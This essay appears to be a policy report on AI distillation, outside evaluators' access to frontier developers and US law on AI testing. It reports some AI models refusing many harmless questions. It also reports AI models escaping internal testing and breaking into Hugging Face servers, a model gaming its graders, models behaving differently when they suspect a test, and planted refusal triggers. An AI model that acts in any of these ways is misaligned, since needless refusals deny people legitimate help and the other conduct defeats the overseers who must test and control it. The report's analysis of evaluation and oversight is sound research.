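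*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. The researchers gave a teacher model a hidden rule to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared. Student models trained on the teacher's text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on its full probabilities could inherit much more. Abilities measured by benchmarks transferred in both cases. A model refuses only a small share of ordinary requests, so a collection of its coding answers may teach a student to code while containing few refusals. However, the experiment tested a planted trigger, which isn't the same as a normal safeguard.

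Some results are more encouraging. In one privacy test in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a distilled model leaked information in 50% of cases, against 97% for an ordinary model. But it also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary model. Researchers can also pass on safety deliberately. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes student models that kept much of their teacher's resistance to harmful requests even after further training, although the effect was weaker when teacher and student came from different model families. A laboratory that distills Claude for its coding skill presumably isn't trying to pass on its safety.

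Government testers have assessed two models from companies named in the advisory. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would also help to develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open models. Neither assessment examined whether distillation caused these weaknesses. The companies may instead have put less work into safeguards.

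K3 was also much less capable of cyberattacks than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the American models completed 28.5. In a harder test of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of its target, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If so, distillation passes on less of the dangerous ability than developers fear.

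I think the safety argument is partly right, but the danger comes from publishing a capable model, whether or not its maker distilled it. Some of a closed model's protection comes from separate classifiers on the developer's servers, which a student model can't learn from the closed model's text. But CAISI notes that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, so even a student with perfect refusals would lose that protection once its owner published the weights.

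### Free riding

The commercial argument is simpler. In a February memo to lawmakers, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). A developer pays for the research, including the ideas that fail, and has to earn the money back through its prices. A rival that copies the result can charge less. If investors expect that, they will put less money into the next model, and rivals will eventually have less to copy.

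Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, worries that China is doing this on purpose. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), he says that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend" and then leap ahead when American investment falters. He didn't give a source for the percentage. It implies larger savings from distillation than Epoch AI's estimate, under which a laboratory would still pay for well over a tenth of the computing.

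The obvious reply is that developers have also been free riders, since they trained on books, websites and code that other people wrote, often without asking. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that developers learned from open-source software, published research and their own users, and warns that letting them learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them would concentrate the industry further.

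This is a good argument against moral outrage and against giving developers a new property right in outputs, but it doesn't show that copying is harmless to investment. Even if both companies free-ride, the second can still reduce the first one's incentive to invest.

The agencies say the distillation had begun by late 2024. Since then Anthropic's annualised revenue has passed $65 billion, and American companies have kept building enormous data centres. So distillation at its present level hasn't made frontier models unprofitable to develop. It might later if copying became faster or more complete, though Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

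A legal defence based on free riding also applies only when the customer or its owner trains models, so it can't justify a ban on start-ups that merely build competing products on Claude.

### Milder measures

In Europe, a developer may fail to justify a refusal if a milder measure would have protected it. Whether a milder measure would be enough also matters for what American law should be.

A contractual ban on training on a model's outputs excludes the fewest people, because the customer keeps the service and gives up one use of it. The ban is hard to enforce because the developer may not notice a breach and may struggle to prove damages. A negotiated contract could help by giving the developer a right to audit or by setting damages in advance. None of this deters a laboratory that opens accounts under false names.

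A cap on each account's usage low enough to stop the distillers would also stop ordinary customers, unless the developer could tell which accounts belonged together. If the 16.5 million exchanges were spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, each account sent fewer than 700, which a busy programmer could easily send. Caps make more sense for a known rival that wants to run comparisons. A test of 5,000 questions, repeated ten times, takes 50,000 exchanges, a third of the number Lambert calls negligible in DeepSeek's case.

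The risk of distillation makes identity checks more important. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says distillers exploit most. These are also the customers with the least money and paperwork. A check is still better than a ban, because an honest applicant can pass it.

Hiding the reasoning withholds the most valuable part of the data. Anthropic already encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to API customers. In *Preserved thinking*, it explains that it has also restricted how customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation, because some had used such edits to extract the reasoning. The restriction applies to all accounts on its newest models, but on several older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Customers whose software rewrites long conversations may have to change it or pay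 for more tokens. Anthropic hasn't said how much distillation these measures have prevented, but everyone can still access the model's answers.

Researchers lose more when developers hide reasoning traces. Anyone studying whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour needs to read those reasons. Lambert recalls that some prominent early research on reasoning used the traces that Google's Gemini once displayed, and suspects Google hid them because it feared distillation.

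Developers can also give suspicious requests a worse answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that when Claude Fable 5 came out, requests that its classifiers flagged as possible distillation went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and users were notified. A separate safeguard against helping people develop frontier models operated without notice. Customers objected, and WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and promised to make that safeguard visible too.

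Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. This seems like a bad idea. Any classifier will sometimes flag an innocent customer, who would then get slightly wrong code or data with no warning. An evaluator who was flagged would publish results that don't describe the model other customers use. A visible refusal does less damage because the customer can complain or go elsewhere.

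### A domestic rival

A competitor in the same country is identifiable and has assets and a reputation to lose, so contracts and audits have some force. For most such customers, banning training on the model's outputs and hiding the model's reasoning should be enough. The developer can cut off a customer that breaks the ban, which gives customers a reason to comply.

SpaceX is a harder case because Musk admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, so OpenAI already knew that Cursor's new owner was capable of breaking a promise. Neither a cap nor a classifier could easily separate data collection from Cursor users' ordinary requests. OpenAI could have asked for audits and a ban on storing answers, but it would have had to trust SpaceX to comply with the ban.

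Even so, OpenAI let Cursor keep its older models during the 76-day notice period, so it evidently considered the risk from them tolerable for a while. OpenAI could have extended that arrangement by giving Cursor each new model some months late. This would have protected OpenAI's newest work and left users a choice, though it would also have made Cursor a worse product. I think OpenAI had a reasonable case for withholding its newest models and a weaker one for withdrawing all of them.

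### A foreign laboratory

Contracts do little against a laboratory in China that uses false names, so refusing service is easier to defend. But all 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported came from companies it had already refused to supply. The refusal presumably made distillation slower and more awkward, since the laboratories had to go through resellers. It couldn't do more without good detection, which would be useful with or without the refusal.

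American law already covers some of the deception. Sokhansanj argues that distillation isn't theft, because the distiller receives only answers that any customer could get. He thinks there is a better claim against someone who uses false accounts to return after a ban, because evading an access control in this way may violate the federal anti-hacking statute even after *Van Buren*. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld convictions of people who used others' credentials to get into protected records on a state website. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) similarly favors sanctioning laboratories for large-scale fraud but not for distillation, which he says no government could effectively ban. He expects that stopping the fraud would slow Chinese progress rather than end it.

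Congress is considering two bills. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the first, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), on 15 April. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), the bill would have the State Department identify and publicly list foreign companies that extract the abilities of closed American models. The government could then sanction those companies or add them to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign parties subject to export restrictions.

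The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that it would cost about $35 million through 2031. The bill hadn't become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. The administration could act without it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that none of the accused companies had been added to the Entity List over distillation.

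Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, announced the second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack, which could be the most important part. Lambert complains in *The distillation panic* that the phrase lumps the abuse of APIs together with a technique that academics and small companies rely on.

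Both bills are about foreign companies. Neither would help OpenAI against SpaceX, or give a developer a new reason to refuse an American start-up.

### An evaluator

An outside evaluator usually has no model to train, so it has little reason to distill, but its requests can look like a distiller's. Anthropic says the signs of distillation are a massive volume of repetitive prompts that concentrate on a few valuable abilities. A tester who wants to know how often Claude will help with a cyberattack also sends thousands of variations on one prompt, and may ask the model to explain its reasoning each time. If the developer judges accounts only by their traffic, it will sometimes ban the tester.

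The developer can avoid this by finding out who the tester is. It can then raise the limits on that account, forbid training on the model's outputs and watch for unusual use. Distillers have posed as security researchers, so some checking is fair. But once a developer has verified an evaluator, it can't plausibly cite distillation to refuse it ordinary API access.

Deeper access carries more risk. An evaluator that receives full probabilities or raw reasoning holds better training data than any ordinary customer does, and somebody could steal it. As with weights, the developer can keep the data on its own servers and let the evaluator work there. This takes staff time and makes the evaluator somewhat less independent, but the tests can still go ahead.

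## What access do outside evaluators get, and what are they refused?

Most people who test a frontier model use an ordinary account and accept the same terms as any other customer. A few organisations negotiate deeper access, and since autumn 2026 some have had agreements to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. A developer can stop an ordinary tester by closing the account. It also decides what an invited evaluator sees, and can keep evidence out of the published report.

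### Testing on an ordinary account

Terms of service forbid much of what safety testers need to do. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit bypassing its safety measures, reverse engineering its models and automatically extracting their outputs. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into a harmful answer it would normally withhold, unless Anthropic has authorised it in advance. Google's prohibited use policy bans getting around safety filters, though Google can make exceptions for educational or scientific work.

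The rules apply whatever the customer's motive, though developers presumably had criminals and competitors in mind. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a chatbot will help a teenager hide an eating disorder. The chatbot will probably refuse a direct request, so she tries role-play, which is a form of jailbreaking. She then scrapes the chat website, using a script to submit 500 versions of the question, because the API version may behave differently. If she also tries to work out the chatbot's hidden instructions, the developer could call it reverse engineering.

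She probably won't be sued, since Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had gone to court over its terms. But if the company her study criticised banned her account, she couldn't repeat the test on the next version of the chatbot.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies for *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They reported that some researchers feared being banned or sued if they tested models or published what they found. Midjourney had already banned an artist who was showing that its image generator could reproduce frames from films. Some companies had programmes for researchers, but the companies chose the participants, so they could favour people who were unlikely to embarrass them.

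Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a safe harbour consisting of two promises: not to sue over good-faith research that followed their rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. Universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, so developers wouldn't have to judge good faith alone, and anyone suspended could appeal. The request was modest, since developers could have kept their safeguards on and their models' internals private.

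Developers' free credits help researchers with the cost of access but don't remove the models' safeguards. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic also gives free credits for safety research. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, so $1,000 buys about 12,500 answers of 2,000 tokens each, before counting the prompts. That is enough for a decent experiment. Anthropic's vetted customers can use Mythos 5.2, which lacks some of those safeguards, but our psychologist is unlikely to qualify because the programme is meant for specialists in fields such as security.

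Developers also pay people to find flaws. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would defeat GPT-5's biology safeguards across a set of ten questions. It chose the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings, so any weakness they found might not become known outside OpenAI.

### What tests of the finished model miss

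Until recently, evaluators with negotiated access often received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research argues that this is too late to catch some of the most serious problems. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo points out that testing the final version could not have prevented the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

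A finished model can also mislead evaluators if it behaves differently when it appears to be in a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 when the rate at which the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A later version may stop mentioning this possibility but still act on it. Evaluators would find nothing suspicious if they saw only that version, but they might notice the mentions appear and then disappear if they could compare versions saved during training.

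The developer's own tests can miss problems too. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus, which strongly tended to seek high scores from its graders. Anthropic's automated checks did not detect severe misalignment, even though the model was quite willing to take part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence for Apollo's view that embedded evaluators are needed, even though Apollo has an interest in arguing this because it wants to be one. Tests of the finished model are still useful for finding out what a customer or a criminal could do with it, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the company can control the versions it uses itself.

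### How evaluators got inside

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered a long questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

METR went further in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

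After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated on site at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days but needed six. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded on 12 September by promising "employee-like access". The two companies have since interpreted those promises quite differently.

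### The autumn 2026 arrangements

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Internal tools, with employee-like access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
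| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | Models' internals |

Anthropic has the broadest arrangement. It has given six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Because Amodei promised ongoing access, METR shouldn't have to negotiate a new visit whenever it has a new question. This "employee-like" access still has limits, as METR found when it assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

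Anthropic is also paying for more evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. METR has less of a conflict because it takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free access and usage from the companies.

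OpenAI's pilots are narrower. Apollo's lasts only four months and Transluce's six weeks, and Transluce hopes to return in 2027 for a more complete assessment. OpenAI also had to approve the staff Transluce sent, and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Goodfire's role least resembles an independent evaluator's. It studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work may help a developer a lot, but it doesn't give the public an audit.

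The limits on evaluators' access to staff are a bigger problem. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantial. That would discourage employees who think management is ignoring a danger, the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

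OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it doesn't change what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but considers them a retreat from the September promise.

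### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators have gained some freedom to publish since 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with testers. Testers had to get written approval before publishing research, and the contract terms and anything a model produced before its public release were confidential. An evaluator who found a serious problem could have needed OpenAI's permission to report it, and also to disclose the terms that prevented it from doing so.

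Apollo now has better terms and plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect what readers can judge, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

Conversations with staff are harder to use, because Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety check was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for proof in the logs only if OpenAI had given it access to them. If Apollo had no proof and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say publicly only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

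Transluce faces an even stricter rule, because it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Yet risks from internal use are the main argument for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that the internal model it is testing deceives its users, it would have to leave the finding out of its public report. The full version would go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could choose whether to act on it.

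That committee also helps resolve disputes. If OpenAI refuses Transluce access or demands a redaction, Transluce can complain to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, or it can go directly to the committee. This is better than having no one to appeal to, but everyone who hears the complaint belongs to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. Transluce's strongest protection may be its right to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

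METR has similar protection at Anthropic. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's conclusions, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the acceleration assessment, but METR could still give its main conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

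Readers therefore know that METR's conclusions depend on hidden evidence, and roughly what kind, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it, so another expert might reach a different conclusion.

Still, Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its rights to suppress criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report's claims about AI-driven research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, citing the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. The review was public and quite harsh, but Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later.

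Evaluators nevertheless depend on developers' goodwill. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models' capabilities. METR produced twelve in partnership with the developer and three without any company involvement. All three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team, which publish their models' weights. METR can also test closed models after release without the developer's help, but only with the access that ordinary customers get.

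Government evaluators aren't guaranteed access either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute might not get to test the companies' latest models.

### The Apollo dispute

OpenAI's pilot with Apollo ran into a problem over its scope within three weeks of being announced. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

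OpenAI had announced something much bigger. Apollo was going to investigate four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
- Strong tests did not provoke such behaviour.
- Models had not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

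Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the four claims.

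The two accounts may be partly compatible. Apollo's first report is supposed to cover training and its second to cover the other three claims, so OpenAI may have meant to start with a small part of the first report and add more later. Chen's word "initial" suggests this. But Meinke was talking about the full scope. If he is right, Apollo can't say much about internal use, and it couldn't properly assess even the first claim, because the problem could come from a part of training it doesn't see.

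OpenAI's announcement also promised only "selected" models and "relevant" data, and a contract that lets the developer decide what is relevant doesn't guarantee much. On the public evidence, Apollo's complaint looks fair, because even the first stage was supposed to include several kinds of evidence about more than one model. But the talks were still going on when these reports appeared, and OpenAI could still widen access.

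The dispute became public partly because the pilot's terms allow Apollo to describe the limits on its work. An evaluator would have had more trouble complaining publicly under the confidentiality terms that OpenAI published in 2025. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* notes that Apollo had already said the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so the dispute doesn't mean that Apollo began with unrealistic expectations.

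### Why developers set limits

Security is a good reason to control how evaluators work. A remote evaluator needs login details that somebody could steal, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker with deep enough access might take a model's weights or remove its safety controls. But these risks are mostly a reason to have evaluators work in the company's office on company laptops, not a reason to show very little to evaluators who have already passed the company's checks.

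Trade secrets are harder to protect, because people who work in an office overhear conversations and see things unrelated to their task. Access to Slack would show evaluators business plans and private messages as well as safety discussions. Developers can keep evaluators away from unrelated projects, log what they open and bar them from joining a competitor for some time afterwards. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators under strict rules could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

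Publishing a secret is different because every competitor can then read it, so Anthropic's redactions are legitimate in principle. But outsiders can't easily check whether they are justified, since almost any detail about how a company trains its models could help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to redact, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. A second evaluator with the same access could also review the redacted evidence, which would reassure readers without revealing it.

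The risk of misuse justifies some delay in publishing evaluators' findings. If an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately would help criminals before the developer could respond. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give developers time to fix a problem before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay should have a limit, though, or a developer could keep a finding private by never finishing the fix.

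Developers also worry about lawsuits. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators in may create similar documents, a risk that others avoid by keeping evaluators out. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments can therefore put well-intentioned companies at a disadvantage, which is one argument for a legal duty that covers every developer.

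The last reason is staff time. Someone has to vet the evaluators, explain the systems and answer questions, and those people are often the engineers the company can least spare. But the developers are large companies, and other industries manage to host outside inspectors. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant. The shortage of qualified evaluators may be a bigger obstacle. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it can't send the same experts everywhere.

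### Competitors as evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through their APIs in summer 2025, and each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Each company found strengths as well as weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better in its simulated tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models declined less often but gave more false answers.

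A competitor brings its own methods and may notice things the developer's tests missed. It also has its own models to compare with the developer's, which most nonprofits don't. Its main weakness is its stake in the result. It might exaggerate a flaw to win customers, or go easy on a company that is about to test it in return. Publishing the tests helps with both problems because others can then repeat the tests.

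The 2025 exercise covered only models the public could already use, so it couldn't show how either company monitored its internal agents or what happened during training. A competitor is also the evaluator a developer is least likely to embed, since it could use almost anything it learned inside the company to improve its own models.

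## Does any law give evaluators a right to test?

No American law entitles a particular outside evaluator to test a frontier model against the developer's wishes. Several laws make it harder to sue or prosecute someone who tests without permission, but the developer can still close the tester's account. In the European Union, officials can demand access to a model, and developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against the evaluators they admit.

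### Why antitrust law rarely helps

An outside evaluator usually doesn't compete with the developer, which makes an antitrust claim hard to bring. A private plaintiff has to prove *antitrust injury*, a loss caused by weakened competition. The Supreme Court established this requirement in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick made bowling equipment and had taken over bowling centres whose owners couldn't pay what they owed it. Competing centres sued, arguing that the takeovers were unlawful and had deprived them of the extra profits they would have made if the failing centres had closed. They lost because the harm they claimed came from continued competition.

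Suppose a dominant developer bans a university laboratory that has been measuring how often the developer's model gives dangerous medical advice. The laboratory loses a research project, and the public may lose a useful warning. But the laboratory has no antitrust injury, because nobody pays more for a model and no competing developer loses a sale as a result of the ban. METR would also have trouble claiming damages, because only plaintiffs injured in their "business or property" can do so, and METR takes no payment for its assessments.

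Courts have sometimes allowed suits by people who don't compete with the defendant. In *Blue Shield of Virginia v. McCready* (1982), a health plan paid for treatment by psychiatrists but not by psychologists, unless the psychologist billed through a doctor. The Supreme Court let a patient sue over psychologist's bills she had paid herself, because the alleged conspirators hurt psychologists by refusing to reimburse their patients. An evaluator could try this argument if a developer banned it to suppress a comparison that a competitor's model would win. Buyers might then stay with the worse model, which would harm competition. But the evaluator would need evidence of that plan and proof of monopoly power, and courts have applied *McCready* narrowly.

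The Justice Department and the FTC can sue without proving antitrust injury, but they would still have to show that keeping out an evaluator harmed competition.

### Could auditing be a market of its own?

A commercial auditor has a better argument because it can say that auditing AI models is a separate market and that the developer is shutting it out. Such a market is already forming. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited audits of AI systems. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Desai, describes a new offering, from an accountants' association and a certification company, that pairs a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents.

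The auditor would rely on *Kodak*, the 1992 case about copier repairs. Kodak sold photocopiers and microfilm equipment, and it also sold parts and repairs for them. In the early 1980s independent companies began repairing Kodak machines, often for much less than Kodak charged. Kodak responded by selling parts only to owners who hired Kodak for repairs or repaired their own machines.

Kodak argued that it couldn't have market power over repairs because it faced strong competition in copiers, and people would buy another brand if it overcharged for repairs. The Supreme Court refused to assume this without a trial, because existing owners couldn't easily switch and new buyers might struggle to work out the lifetime cost in advance. A jury later awarded the independents about $72 million after trebling. An appeals court upheld the finding of liability but threw out part of the award.

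In the auditor's version, the model is the copier and the audit is the repair. The parts are what a serious test needs and only the developer can supply, such as raw reasoning traces and a version with reduced safeguards. This argument would get around the difficulty that no developer clearly dominates the market for models, because Kodak didn't dominate the market for copiers either.

But Kodak competed with the independents for the same customers, and it gained their revenue when they left. A developer normally buys audits of its own model or accepts them for free, rather than selling them, and picking one auditor over another harms competition no more than choosing an accountant does. Kodak's customers were also stuck with expensive machines, whereas a customer who pays by the token can move to a developer that allows better audits. The auditor would also face *Trinko*, decided twelve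 years after *Kodak*. A developer that has never sold access to its model's internals could argue, as Verizon did, that there were no earlier voluntary dealings for a court to restore.

The claim would be more plausible if a developer part-owned an auditing firm, gave access only to that firm, and had customers, such as banks, that needed a certificate before they could use the model. The developer would then profit from keeping other auditors out. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture doesn't go that far, since Anthropic also gives METR access. If an auditor won such a case, the ruling would help firms that sell audits but not a professor who publishes her results for free.

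### Contracts that forbid reviews

A tester who already has an account needs protection from terms that stop her from publishing. New York's attorney general won the best-known case against such a term. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, stated on its disks and download page that customers could not publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its consent. In 1999 an online magazine, Network World Fusion, asked for permission to review the company's firewall, Gauntlet. The company apparently refused, but the magazine included Gauntlet in a comparison of six firewalls. Network Associates disliked the results and protested, quoting the clause.

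A New York trial court banned Network Associates' no-reviews clause in January 2003, but for narrow reasons, set out in FindLaw's *People v. Network Associates*. The clause presented the ban on reviews as one of several "rules and regulations", but the licence agreement contained no such ban and described itself as the entire agreement. The wording was deceptive because customers could conclude that some outside law prohibited reviews. The judge also called the language unenforceable but didn't explain why, as Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* points out.

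The court ordered Network Associates to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before using any new language restricting reviews, but the court didn't recognise a general right to test software. A developer that put a plain ban on publishing test results in the contract itself wouldn't be deceiving anyone in the same way. Network Associates showed the court other companies' licences with similar bans, and Princeton CITP describes such clauses as common in database licences and a major obstacle to database research.

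Congress went further in 2016 with the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids terms in standard contracts that forbid or penalise an individual's review of a company's products, services or conduct. The act defines a review to include a "performance assessment", so it probably protects someone who publishes test results from an ordinary chatbot account. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce it.

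The act protects what people publish but not the methods they use to get their results, so a developer can still forbid jailbreaking. It applies only to form contracts that the individual had no real chance to negotiate. That excludes Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, and probably most agreements that a university or company signs. Sellers can still protect trade secrets and confidential information, and the act doesn't require a company to keep serving a customer who has criticised it.

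### Computer crime and copyright

Breaking a developer's rules is not usually a federal crime under *Van Buren* (2021). The defendant, a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate, won because his job already gave him access to the database, whatever his reason for using it. A researcher who asks a chatbot forbidden questions through her own account is in a similar position. A federal judge in Washington took a similar view a year earlier, in a case about academics who wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test for discrimination.

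Some kinds of testing are still risky. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier. A jailbreak that extracts another user's data would be harder to defend than one that produces an offensive poem. Returning after a ban is also risky. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. An evaluator who lost an account and opened another under a different name would be doing something similar.

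The Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues quote its 2022 definition, which covers testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to promote security or safety. State prosecutors don't have to follow the policy, and a developer can still sue.

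The policy also fits some AI research badly. A flaw that exposes customers' files is clearly a security flaw, but one that lets a chatbot help a teenager hide an eating disorder may not be. Longpre and colleagues extended the definition to cover any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally rules out, but prosecutors haven't promised to do the same.

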